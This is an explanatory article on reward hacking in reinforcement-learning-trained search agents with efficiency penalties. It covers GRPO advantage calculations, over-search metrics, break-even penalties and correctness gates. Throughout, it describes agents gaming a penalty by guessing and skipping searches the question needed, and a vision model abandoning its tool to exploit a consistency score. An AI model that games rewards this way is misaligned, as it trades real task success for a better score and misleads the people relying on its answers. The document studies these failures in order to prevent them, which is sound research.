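# Reward hacking in search agents trained with efficiency penalties, and the training schedules meant to prevent it

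## How search agents are trained and what reward hacking means for them

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by alternating between reasoning and querying a search engine. Developers usually train one by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and updates to the model make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the agent tends to search more often than it needs to, and each search takes time and money. Developers can discourage this with an efficiency penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of searches. But an agent can also reduce this deduction by skipping searches that the question needed. An agent that lowers its penalty this way but fails the task is reward hacking.

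Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents once and writes its answer from them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* that search agents have more control over the process. A typical RAG system can't revise a query that brought back the wrong documents, whereas a search agent decides when to search, what to ask and how to use the result. A search penalty influences how the agent makes these decisions.

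### One question, from query to answer

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that later work often uses as a baseline, and they print one of its trajectories in full. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, searches, returned text and answer. In this one, the question asks for the city and state where a singer was born, and identifies her only by her perfume, "Curious". Answering it takes two hops, because the agent must identify the singer before it can look up her birthplace.

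The model begins with a sentence of reasoning about what it has to find, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information" between two markers that open and close a search. The program that runs the model detects the closing marker, stops the generation, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the best-matching passages into the text. These name Britney Spears. The model reasons again and searches for her birthplace, and the new passage gives McComb, Mississippi. Although it now has everything it needs, the model sends a third query, about the location of McComb, and reads the result before writing "McComb, Mississippi" between the answer markers, which ends the trajectory. A limit of four actions would have stopped it if it had kept searching.

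Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, but it looks more like confusion. Just before the query, the model writes that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and that it must now find out which city and state that is. For comparison, the researchers put the question to a model trained similarly but without a search engine. It identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

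### What the reward measures

The score in this kind of training is an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer alone. Its simplest form is exact match: 1 if the answer is the same string as the reference answer, 0 if it is not. The usual alternative, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer):

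F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the agent answers only "McComb", its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The answer "McComb, Mississippi, United States" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also about 0.67. Exact match gives both answers zero.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used F1 as the reward in *SAAS*, a method for reducing excess search, because it provides a smoother signal. But when Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared F1 with exact match on a 7-billion-parameter model in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, training on F1 gave the worse agent, even when measured by F1 (0.471 on average, against 0.496 after training on exact match). They traced the instability of F1 training to runs in which the agent stopped giving answers, which earned the same zero as giving wrong ones.

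Neither reward includes the number of searches. An agent that finds McComb in two searches scores 1, as does one that takes three or one that remembers the fact and doesn't search. Searching affects the score only through accuracy, and this shapes how the agent learns to search. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) varied the search engine during training. With an engine that returned random noise, the agent learned to avoid searching altogether, while with a weak keyword engine it searched often and inefficiently. A good engine makes searching useful, and the number of searches rose during the original *Search-R1* training. Neither reward discourages extra searches that don't help the agent answer but don't reduce its accuracy either.

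### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The training algorithm determines how much a small deduction from the reward counts. Many search agents use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. GRPO removes that model and compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same question.

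For each question the current model produces a group of trajectories, five in the *Search-R1* experiments with GRPO. The reward function scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every trajectory:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model attempts the perfume question four times and answers McComb, Mississippi, three times and Houston once, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct trajectory gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, about +0.58, and the wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433, about −1.73. (Software that divides the sum of squared deviations by three rather than four gets +0.5 and −1.5.) The update raises the probability of the text the model wrote in the correct trajectories and lowers it for the wrong one, in proportion to the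 advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can usefully move any probability, and another term discourages drift from a frozen copy of the starting model.

The trajectory also includes passages that the search engine returned, which the model did not write. Jin and colleagues leave these passages out of the update. In their PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average exact-match score from 0.343 to 0.431.

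In its outcome-reward form, GRPO gives all the text in a trajectory the same advantage. If one of the three correct attempts included the pointless query about the location of McComb, that query gets the same +0.58 as the two queries that found the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages in groups with nearly uniform results, because their standard deviation is small. In a group of eight with four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1; if only one answer is wrong, it gets −2.65. If all answers are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which uses the same formula with rewards of 1 and 0, is about this saturation. A search penalty changes this by making the rewards of equally correct trajectories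 differ.

GRPO can also fail without an efficiency penalty. Jin and colleagues found that it learned faster than PPO but that its reward collapsed after many steps, and Xu and colleagues rated it the least stable of the three algorithms they compared. A collapse during training with a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it, unless the same set-up does not collapse without the penalty.

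### Reward hacking, and a failure that resembles it

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward that training optimises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if the expected true reward can never fall when the expected proxy reward rises. This condition is so strict that, over the set of all stochastic policies (all possible ways of behaving, including those that involve chance), it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant.

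For a search agent, the true reward might be correct answers without wasted searches, and the proxy might be correctness minus a penalty per search. The two diverge when the penalty is larger than what a search adds to the chance of a correct answer, because the proxy then favours guessing. The theorem implies that no nontrivial penalty is safe against every conceivable behaviour, but it does not show whether training will find the bad behaviour or how bad the result would be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the more general point that knowing a proxy is hackable does not establish whether the policy it produces is beneficial or harmful. These questions have to be answered empirically for each penalty.

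A plain outcome reward is also an imperfect proxy, because it ignores how much the agent searches. Tang and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only for what happens once an efficiency penalty is added, and they apply it to two things that are better treated separately.

One form of reward hacking is gaming the penalty. The agent lowers its deduction without becoming efficient in the way the penalty was meant to encourage, most simply by guessing. A fixed penalty deducts the same amount for every search, so it cannot distinguish "disciplined restraint from lazy guessing". Even an agent that searches well can start guessing if that earns a higher reward.

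The other is crowding out, where most of the learning signal comes from the penalty rather than the correctness of answers, even if the agent has found no loophole. An untrained agent gets few answers right however it searches, so the rewards for its trajectories may differ mainly because of the search count. It then learns to search less before it has learned what searching is good for. Tang and colleagues describe this danger when they warn against activating a penalty too early.

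Gaming and crowding out can look the same on a training chart, with searches falling and accuracy falling or failing to rise. Fixing gaming requires changing what the penalty measures, while crowding out may need only a smaller penalty weight or a later start. If accuracy was good when the penalty was introduced and then dropped while the total reward kept rising, gaming is the more likely explanation. Crowding out is more likely if accuracy never rose much in the first place. Both can occur in a single run.

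### Over-search and under-search

Tang and colleagues distinguish two forms of over-search, unnecessary and redundant. A search is unnecessary if the model already knew the answer, and redundant if the agent had already collected enough evidence. The query about McComb's location was redundant. Under-search is the opposite error, in which the agent answers without a search that the question needed. An agent that had answered Houston from memory would have under-searched.

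*Search Wisely* (2025) defines over-search and under-search for individual steps. A search step is over-search if the model could have derived the step's result from its own knowledge and the preceding steps. A step without a search is under-search if its result is wrong. The second definition is easy to apply but too broad, because it also includes reasoning errors that no search would have fixed. *MetaRAG* (2026) uses a language model to judge the narrower question of whether the agent answered prematurely, with evidence that was insufficient or that it misused in a way that should have prompted another search.

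Lucky guesses are hard to classify. An agent that guesses Mississippi and happens to be right has made no error by the *Search Wisely* definition. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) defines under-search as proceeding from an unreliable state, whatever the outcome, so it would count the guess as an error. The second definition is safer for judging a penalty, because a reward based on final answers gives lucky guesses full credit. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how reliable the model's knowledge was.

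All of these definitions depend on the model. One model may have to look up the answer to a question that another can answer from memory. The line between these two cases is the search boundary, and a model can cross it on a given question during training.

### Ordering the data and ordering the reward

In machine learning, a curriculum is a deliberate order of training. Researchers usually credit the idea to Bengio and colleagues (2009). In its familiar form, a curriculum orders the data so that the model sees easy examples before hard ones. For instance, a search agent could practise on one-hop questions before two-hop questions, with the same reward throughout.

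A curriculum can also change the reward instead of the data, as two robotics papers do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) trains first on a subset of the reward terms and then on the full reward. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) starts with the task reward alone and gradually adds the auxiliary terms once the agent meets a performance criterion, so that they do not interfere with learning the task. Staged training of search agents, in which the penalty is added only after a period of training on the outcome reward, is a curriculum of this kind.

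The reasons for delaying a second reward term do not always apply to search penalties. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) ties the weight of its second reward term to performance on the main task, because that term comes from a network that is still learning and produces noise at the start. A penalty per search is exact from the first step, so any early harm must have another cause, and crowding out is the obvious candidate.

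### The usual test bed

Much of the research on search penalties uses the experimental set-up from *Search-R1*. Jin and colleagues trained their agent on the combined training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and received three passages per query. They tested it on seven question-answering benchmarks, three single-hop (one fact suffices) and four multi-hop. The table gives their exact-match scores for 7-billion-parameter models.

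| Benchmark | Type | Source of the questions | Trained without search | Single retrieval (RAG) | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | single-hop | real Google queries | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | single-hop | trivia collected online | 0.539 | 0.585 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | single-hop | facts from the Wikidata database | 0.202 | 0.392 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | facts spread over several Wikipedia pages | 0.242 | 0.299 | 0.433 |
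| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-hop | Wikidata relations combined by fixed patterns | 0.273 | 0.235 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | multi-hop | linked single-hop questions | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.196 |
| Bamboogle | multi-hop | questions written by hand | 0.296 | 0.208 | 0.432 |
| Average | | | 0.276 | 0.304 | 0.431 |

The benchmarks differ in how much searching an agent can skip without losing accuracy. A model without a search engine answers more than half of TriviaQA correctly, so much of the searching there is unnecessary, but it answers only 8 per cent of MuSiQue correctly. Single retrieval does worse than no retrieval on three of the four multi-hop sets, which suggests that an agent penalized into stopping after one search could lose most of the benefit of searching.

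Scores from different papers are not necessarily comparable, even when the papers share a test bed. Xu and colleagues repeated the *Search-R1* training with a 7-billion-parameter model and got an average of 0.403, whereas *Search-R1* reported 0.431 for one version of that model and 0.385 for another. Tang and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, which is more lenient than exact match, and their *Search-R1* baseline of the same size scores 42.9 per cent by that measure. Differences of two or three points between a penalised agent and an unpenalised one are therefore hard to interpret unless the same team trained both and scored them in the same way.

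## Measuring unnecessary search before penalising it

Before penalising searches, a developer should measure how many are unnecessary and why. If the agent mostly looks up things it already knows, the penalty has to discourage the first search. If it mostly keeps searching after finding the answer, the penalty has to discourage later searches but not the first. Counting searches isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the total may be the same in both.

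### Three measures on an invented log

Tang and colleagues report three measures. The average search count is the number of searches divided by the number of questions. The question-level over-search ratio is the share of questions on which the agent searches, counting only questions that the model can answer correctly with search turned off. The step-level ratio is the share of all searches that are redundant (made after the agent had enough evidence).

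The log below is invented. It records five questions put to one agent.

| Question | Correct with search turned off? | Searches | Searches after enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 0 |
| B | yes | 1 | 0 |
| C | yes | 2 | 1 |
| D | no | 3 | 2 |
| E | no | 4 | 2 |

The agent made 10 searches on 5 questions, so the average search count is 2. It could have answered A, B and C from memory but searched on B and C, so the question-level ratio is 2/3, or 67 per cent. It made five of the ten searches after it already had enough evidence, so the step-level ratio is 50 per cent. Multiplying the average search count by the step-level ratio gives an average of 1 redundant search per question.

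The search count comes directly from the log. The question-level ratio needs a second run with search turned off, and the step-level ratio needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide when the evidence was sufficient.

An agent that never searches would have a search count of 0, a question-level ratio of 0, and an undefined step-level ratio, because there are no searches to divide by. It would also get D and E wrong, so these measures mean little unless accuracy is reported next to them.

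### What outcome-only training does

Tang and colleagues trained an agent on the outcome reward alone. The share of trajectories without a search fell almost to zero by step 50. The share of searches made after the agent already had sufficient evidence kept rising and approached 50 per cent.

Searching often helps on hard questions, so training makes the model search more in general. The outcome reward does not depend on the number of searches, so training does not discourage searching on questions the model can answer from memory.

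The finished agents behaved the same way. Tang and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on the outcome reward and tested them on the seven usual benchmarks. All three models searched on every question they could have answered from memory, giving a question-level ratio of 100 per cent on every benchmark.

Outcome rewards do not inevitably lead to this, though. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent, which Tang and colleagues tested as a baseline, had an average question-level ratio of 82.8 per cent, ranging from 64.3 per cent on Bamboogle to 97.9 per cent on Natural Questions. That is still a lot of unnecessary searching, but developers should measure it in their own agent rather than assume the worst case.

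### Why the step-level figures disagree

In the same evaluation, the three GRPO agents had average step-level ratios of 13.3 to 15.6 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with a training chart where the share of redundant searches approaches half.

Most of the explanation is probably that Tang and colleagues define the step-level ratio differently in their appendix on metrics. There, they count a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the search query agrees with the retrieved documents. This definition is based on what the model already knew, while the training chart is based on what the agent had already found.

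The two definitions can cover entirely different searches. Suppose the model could have answered two of the ten queries in the invented log from memory: the only query for B and the first one for C. The appendix definition gives 2/10, or 20 per cent, and neither search is among the five that came after enough evidence. If the agent looks up an obscure birthplace three times for question D, the second and third searches are redundant by the first definition but not by the appendix definition, because the model still can't recall the birthplace unaided.

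The benchmark results fit this reading. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO agent searched most often on 2WikiMultiHopQA, averaging 3.86 searches per question, but its step-level ratio was lowest there, at 3.7 per cent. On TriviaQA, where the model can answer many more questions without searching, it averaged 2.26 searches per question and the ratio was 30.1 per cent.

But the definitions may not account for the whole gap. The training chart and the evaluation cover different questions, and Tang and colleagues don't explain how they decided, for the chart, when the evidence was sufficient. They also interpret a lower step-level ratio in the evaluation as a sign that an agent has learned to stop once it has enough evidence, but the appendix definition can't establish that.

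Even with a single definition, the ratio can be misleading when agents search different amounts. On TriviaQA, Search-R1 had a higher step-level ratio than the GRPO agent (37.8 against 30.1 per cent), but it searched half as often, so it made fewer redundant searches per question (about 0.42 against about 0.68).

### Avoidable steps in *Search Wisely*

An earlier measurement found that Search-R1 could have avoided 27.7 per cent of its search steps. For R1-Searcher, another agent trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 20.2 per cent. *Search Wisely* obtained these figures on the four multi-hop benchmarks, with 7-billion-parameter versions of both agents, as follows:

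1. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, split each trajectory into steps.
2. For each step with a search, the researchers kept everything the agent had produced up to that point, including its reasoning just before the query.
3. They added a sentence committing the agent to answer the query from its own knowledge, and let it continue without searching.
4. QwQ-32B compared this answer with the one the agent had reached by searching. If the two were equivalent, the search counted as avoidable.

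The paper describes these as steps that the agent could have answered correctly without searching, but the procedure tests only whether the two answers agree. If the agent gives the same wrong answer both times, the search still counts as avoidable, even though the agent may have needed a better query rather than fewer searches.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the procedure in *HiPRAG* because, they argued, the added sentence can clash with the agent's reasoning and produce unnatural answers. They instead gave the model the search query as a separate question, without the preceding text, and used a judge model to compare its answer with what the agent had concluded from its search. Tang and colleagues adopted this approach for their step-level ratio.

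With the new detector, agents trained without any reward for efficiency had over-search rates of only 3.8 to 8.4 per cent. One likely reason is that the model no longer has access to the passages it retrieved earlier, so the detector misses searches that repeat them.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless compare their best agent's unnecessary-search rate of 2.3 per cent with the "over 27%" of earlier work. Their own detector gave a rate of 5.2 per cent for the same model trained without the efficiency reward, so the like-for-like improvement is from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent. Tang and colleagues got 19.5 per cent when they tested a HiPRAG agent of the same size.

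Rates this low also make the judge's errors matter more. Wu and colleagues checked 200 trajectories by hand and found that over-search detection was right 98.3 per cent of the time, but an error rate of 1.7 per cent is large next to an over-search rate of 2.3 per cent. Over-search rates are therefore useful for comparing agents under one detector but have almost no value for comparing agents across papers.

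### The search boundary moves

Tang and colleagues also found that the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7 per cent at training step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300. The model may have memorised new facts, or it may have become better at reasoning from what it already knew or at giving answers in the expected form.

Suppose a developer labels each question at step 100 according to whether the model needs to search, and keeps those labels. By step 300, at least 11.6 per cent of all questions are labelled "needs search" although the model can now answer them from memory. These are nearly half of the questions it can answer without searching. A penalty based on the old labels would not discourage these unnecessary searches. The old labels would do more harm if the model lost the ability to answer some questions from memory, because the penalty would then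 apply to searches it needs.

*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) found a similar effect in image generation. After fine-tuning, image generators produced good images for more prompts than before without a search for reference material.

A yes-or-no label also hides how reliable the model's knowledge is. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) samples several answers to each question without retrieval and records the share that are correct. It also measures how similar the answers are, since a model that gives a different answer each time has no stable belief, even if one of the answers is right. This gives a better estimate than a single attempt, but it uses a frozen copy of the base model, so the estimate can become outdated in the same way. A developer who uses the question-level ratio to track training has to repeat the run without search at each checkpoint.

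### When an extra search is verification

A search that confirms what an agent already remembered isn't necessarily wasted, because the agent could not have known in advance that its memory was right. The measures above would still count it as over-search. If an agent is right about a certain kind of fact, such as dates, 60 per cent of the time, checking is sensible, yet a detector may flag the check every time the agent was right.

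What matters is how likely the search is to change the answer for the better. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's answer is already right, *c* the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that a check spoils a right one, for instance by returning a misleading passage. The expected gain in accuracy is

gain = (1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *s*

If, as an illustration, checking corrects a wrong answer half the time (*c* = 0.5) and spoils a right one 5 per cent of the time (*s* = 0.05), an agent that is right 70 per cent of the time gains 0.15 − 0.035, or 11.5 percentage points, from checking. An agent that is right 98 per cent of the time loses about 4 points, even before counting the resources the search uses. The query about McComb's location was an example of the second case, since the agent had just read that the town was in Mississippi.

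*Search Wisely* also compared the number of searches with the number of hops that MuSiQue's creators had annotated for each question. Search-R1 searched more times than there were hops on 51.2 per cent of the questions, and R1-Searcher on 10.6 per cent. The paper treats these as likely over-search. But Search-R1 answered only 17 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 31 per cent of the questions on which its searches matched the hops, so many of the extra searches may have been attempts to recover from a bad query or an unhelpful passage. Most did not lead to a correct answer, but a penalty that removed them could still affect accuracy.

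Agents may also repeat checks because they are short of ideas, rather than because they doubt earlier results. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language-model agents chose which candidates to measure in a noisy experiment, and three of the five models re-tested old candidates too often. Giving the agents a list of promising untested candidates reduced the re-testing, which suggests that they had run short of ideas about what to try next. If search agents behave similarly, which nobody has shown, better queries might reduce redundant searching more than a penalty would.

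### What the measures miss

The most important omission from the over-search measure is under-search, where an agent fails to search when it needs to. *Search Wisely* measured this separately by taking the steps in which the agent did not search and comparing its answers with reference answers from GPT-4o. Search-R1 was wrong in 34 per cent of these steps and R1-Searcher in 63 per cent. R1-Searcher therefore had a much higher under-search rate, although its over-search rate was lower.

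Measurements of unnecessary search also depend on the documents being searched. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested six existing models and replaced an up-to-date Wikipedia with a noisy document collection. The models' cost per correct response rose 3.6-fold, largely because they searched more, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (70.1 against 71.4 per cent).

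The usual benchmarks don't include questions that have no answer, such as who will win an election decades from now. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but it lowered the rate at which the models correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

Xie and colleagues look for the point where further searching stops improving accuracy over a whole set of questions. They don't label individual searches, because a model may be right for the wrong reasons or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads more. When they raised the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while the cost kept rising. A developer can run this test without a judge to decide which searches are redundant,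 but it shows only how much searching is useful on average.

Their measure of cost, tokens per correctness, combines searching and accuracy in one number:

cost = (generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) / correct responses

The sums run over all questions, and declining to answer an unanswerable question counts as correct. The formula includes the resources used to read long passages, which a search count ignores. But it can favour guessing, because a wrong answer that uses few resources adds little to the total. The nine models averaged 382 without search and 765 with it, so by this measure they did better without search, although they answered fewer questions correctly. Hermes3-3B without search had the best score, the lowest in the comparison, but it answered only 35 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, fewer than any other model.

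## How a penalty on searching gets gamed

An agent can lower its search penalty by dropping either wasted searches or ones it needed, and a fixed penalty rewards both equally. Whether dropping a search increases the agent's total reward depends on how much accuracy the search adds. How strongly the agent learns to drop it depends on the training algorithm, which can turn a tiny deduction into a large update.

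### The break-even point

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a charge *a* for each of the *N* searches:

reward = correct − a × N

Let p(N) be the agent's chance of being right after N searches, and p(0) its chance if it answers from memory. The expected reward is p(N) − aN for searching and p(0) for guessing, so guessing pays when

p(N) − p(0) < aN

At a = 0.05, three searches reduce the reward by 0.15, so they must raise accuracy by at least 15 percentage points to avoid lowering the average reward. An agent that is right 50 per cent of the time from memory and 62 per cent after three searches receives an average reward of 0.50 by guessing and 0.47 by searching. The penalty favours guessing in this case, although guessing is 12 percentage points less accurate.

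On multi-hop questions, the first search often achieves little by itself. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 10 per cent from memory, 12 per cent after one search and 60 per cent after two. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the expected rewards are 0.10, 0.07 and 0.50. Two searches are best, but an agent that mostly answers from memory and occasionally tries a single search will get a lower reward when it searches. Training can reinforce the two-search strategy only after the agent makes both searches in one attempt and uses them well.

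### Charging only for correct answers

Some designs apply the deduction only when the answer is correct, a rule called a correctness gate. All wrong answers then earn 0, so the agent can't save anything by failing cheaply. The expected reward for searching becomes p(N) × (1 − aN), and guessing pays when

p(0) > p(N) × (1 − aN)

The agent in the first example now earns about 0.53 (0.62 × 0.85) by searching and 0.50 by guessing. If it were right 55 per cent of the time from memory, guessing would still earn more.

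With the gate, the searches must raise accuracy by aN × p(N) rather than aN. If three searches bring the agent to only 20 per cent accuracy, the required gain is 3 points rather than 15. If they bring it to 90 per cent, the required gain is 13.5 points. The gate therefore gives the most protection on hard questions and very little on easy ones.

Tang and colleagues report a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on real benchmarks when it answers from memory, and its accuracy and search count after GRPO training on the outcome reward. The last two columns below are new calculations from those figures. They estimate the break-even penalty, which is the largest penalty per search at which searching still beats answering from memory on average.

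| Benchmark | Accuracy from memory (%) | Accuracy with search (%) | Searches per question | Break-even charge, all answers | Break-even charge, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.7 | 73.9 | 2.26 | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| PopQA | 16.9 | 48.0 | 2.40 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Natural Questions | 28.2 | 48.3 | 2.32 | 0.087 | 0.179 |
| HotpotQA | 28.3 | 57.6 | 3.02 | 0.097 | 0.168 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.7 | 49.2 | 3.86 | 0.061 | 0.124 |
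| MuSiQue | 8.8 | 25.3 | 3.63 | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| Bamboogle | 40.0 | 48.8 | 3.10 | 0.028 | 0.058 |

A search penalty of 0.05 applied to all answers, right or wrong, would make guessing a better policy than searching on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, two multi-hop benchmarks. If the penalty applied only to correct answers, searching would be the better policy on all seven benchmarks, though only narrowly on Bamboogle.

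These estimates probably overstate the advantage of searching. The memory column describes the model before training, and training increases the share of questions it can answer without a search. The averages also hide differences between questions. An agent that could tell which questions it knew would skip the search only on those, but one that couldn't might skip it on a whole class of similar-looking questions.

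An agent could also respond to the penalty by searching more efficiently, provided that it learns to do so before it settles on guessing. The agent that Tang and colleagues trained with their own method scored 22.6 per cent on MuSiQue with 1.30 searches per question. With a penalty of 0.05 per search on all answers, its average reward would be about 0.16, compared with 0.09 for guessing and 0.07 for the outcome-trained agent, which made 3.63 searches per question.

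### How GRPO can magnify a small penalty

Even a small penalty may do harm, despite what the break-even point suggests, because GRPO divides the difference between each trajectory's reward and its group's mean by the group's standard deviation. This can cancel out the size of the penalty. The example below, with groups of four, uses invented numbers.

Suppose an agent tries to answer the question about the singer's birthplace four times, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches, and gets it wrong every time. The penalty is 0.05 per search and applies to wrong answers too. The four rewards have a mean of −0.075 and a standard deviation of about 0.056.

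| Searches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.34 |
| 1 | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −1.34 |

If the first attempt guessed Houston, the update makes that text more likely, including the wrong answer. The attempt with three searches gets the most negative advantage, even if it correctly identified Britney Spears and failed only at the last step. When every attempt at a question is wrong, the model can learn only to search less, because without the penalty all four rewards would be 0 and it would learn nothing from the group.

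A smaller charge would not help. At 0.001 per search, the differences between the rewards would be fifty times smaller, but so would the standard deviation, and the advantages would be the same. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only for extremely small charges.)

In the second group, all four answers are correct, but one attempt includes an extra search, which lowers its reward by *a*. The mean reward is *a*/4 below that of the other three attempts, and the standard deviation is about 0.433*a*. The three shorter attempts therefore get an advantage of +0.58, and the longer one gets −1.73. These are the same advantages as in the earlier example, where three answers were right and one was wrong. The update therefore discourages one extra search as strongly as a wrong answer, whatever the size of the penalty.

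A correctness gate solves the problem in the first group by setting all the rewards to 0. It doesn't help in the second group, where the update still favours the three shorter attempts even if they were lucky guesses and the fourth checked its answer.

The penalty works as intended in some groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose two attempts are correct, one with one search and the other with three, and two are wrong guesses. At a = 0.05, the correct attempts get advantages of about +1.11 and +0.89, and the wrong ones get −1.00. The two extra searches lower the advantage by only 0.22, so correctness remains the main signal.

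Crowding out is therefore most likely when many groups have uniform results. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, about 66 per cent of groups of four will be entirely wrong. If the chance is 50 per cent, only about 6 per cent will be. Early in training, much of the signal can come from groups where the search count is the only difference. A reward based on F1 weakens this effect somewhat, because it doesn't score all wrong answers alike.

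Later in training, more groups are entirely correct, and the penalty is again their only training signal. This is less dangerous if the agent has learned to search well, since the comparison is then between successful attempts. Early in training, the agent may be failing because its queries are bad, and the penalty encourages it to stop searching before it has learned to write better ones.

The effect can also reinforce itself. An agent that searches less will succeed less often on questions that need a search, so more of its groups will contain only wrong answers. Once it stops searching on a question, every attempt gets the same penalty, and training has no successful searches to reward. Removing the penalty at that point might not bring the searching back.

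Some variants of the algorithm, such as Dr. GRPO (2025), subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the division in an experiment discussed below. PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation either, because it doesn't compare attempts within a group.

Without the division, a charge of 0.05 gives advantages between +0.075 and −0.075 in the first group. In the second, the attempt with the extra search gets −0.0375, compared with −0.75 for a wrong answer among three right ones. An extra search then counts one-twentieth as much as a wrong answer, the ratio the developer chose. But removing the division doesn't change the direction of the update or the break-even point. Common optimisers also rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradients, which could restore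 part of the effect if nearly every group is entirely wrong.

### A fixed penalty on a search agent

Tang and colleagues trained a search agent with a fixed penalty on searching before they designed their own method. The number of searches fell sharply, and accuracy was lower than with outcome-only training. They attribute the lower accuracy mainly to the penalty suppressing searches too much. Training collapsed around step 250.

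The comparison with outcome-only training is fairly good evidence against the penalty. Without a penalty, their agent searched more. Their outcome-only GRPO agents also finished training with average accuracies of 46.5 to 53.6 per cent, so collapse was not inevitable. But GRPO sometimes collapses without a penalty, and they describe only one run with this penalty.

They don't state how large the penalty was, which model they trained, or whether the penalty applied to wrong answers. (The penalty of 0.05 used in the examples above comes from their own method.) A large penalty could have given guessing a higher expected reward than searching, and the break-even calculation would then explain the result. If the penalty was small, the division by the standard deviation is the more likely explanation.

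Repeating the run with a search penalty ten times smaller would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the original penalty was probably too high. If searches disappeared just as quickly, the next step would be to rerun without the division.

### Efficiency rewards for other tools

Agents that use tools other than search engines have failed in similar ways. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from ScienceOne AI that answers scientific questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The developers first trained its tool use with this reward:

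reward = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency

The efficiency score was 1 for zero or one tool call and decreased with further calls. The model learned to stop using tools altogether.

The incentive to avoid the tool came from the consistency score, which checked whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether the last cropped image contained enough information to answer the question. An attempt without a tool call skipped the second check, so it could get a high score more easily. The efficiency score didn't discourage a first call, because it was the same for zero calls and one call, but it also gave the model no reason to keep using the tool. The developers add that answering directly was more stable early in training.

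If the two parts had equal weight, as they do in the developers' final reward, a failed crop would lower the reward by 0.15. If half of all crops failed, using the tool would lower the reward by 0.075 on average. Correctness had a weight of 0.5, so the tool would have to raise accuracy by about 15 percentage points to offset this, assuming that wrong answers also received the consistency score.

The same loophole could appear in a search agent. If a developer added a score for the relevance of retrieved passages but skipped it when there were none, an agent could avoid the risk of a low score by never searching. *S1-VL* does not report how much accuracy the failed run lost, so it is better evidence of how an agent can abandon a tool than of how much harm this does.

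Normann and colleagues did measure the effect on success. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to carry out security tasks in rounds, where a round is one call to the model plus any tools it uses. The basic reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure. One variant added a bonus for finishing quickly:

bonus = 1 − rounds / 20

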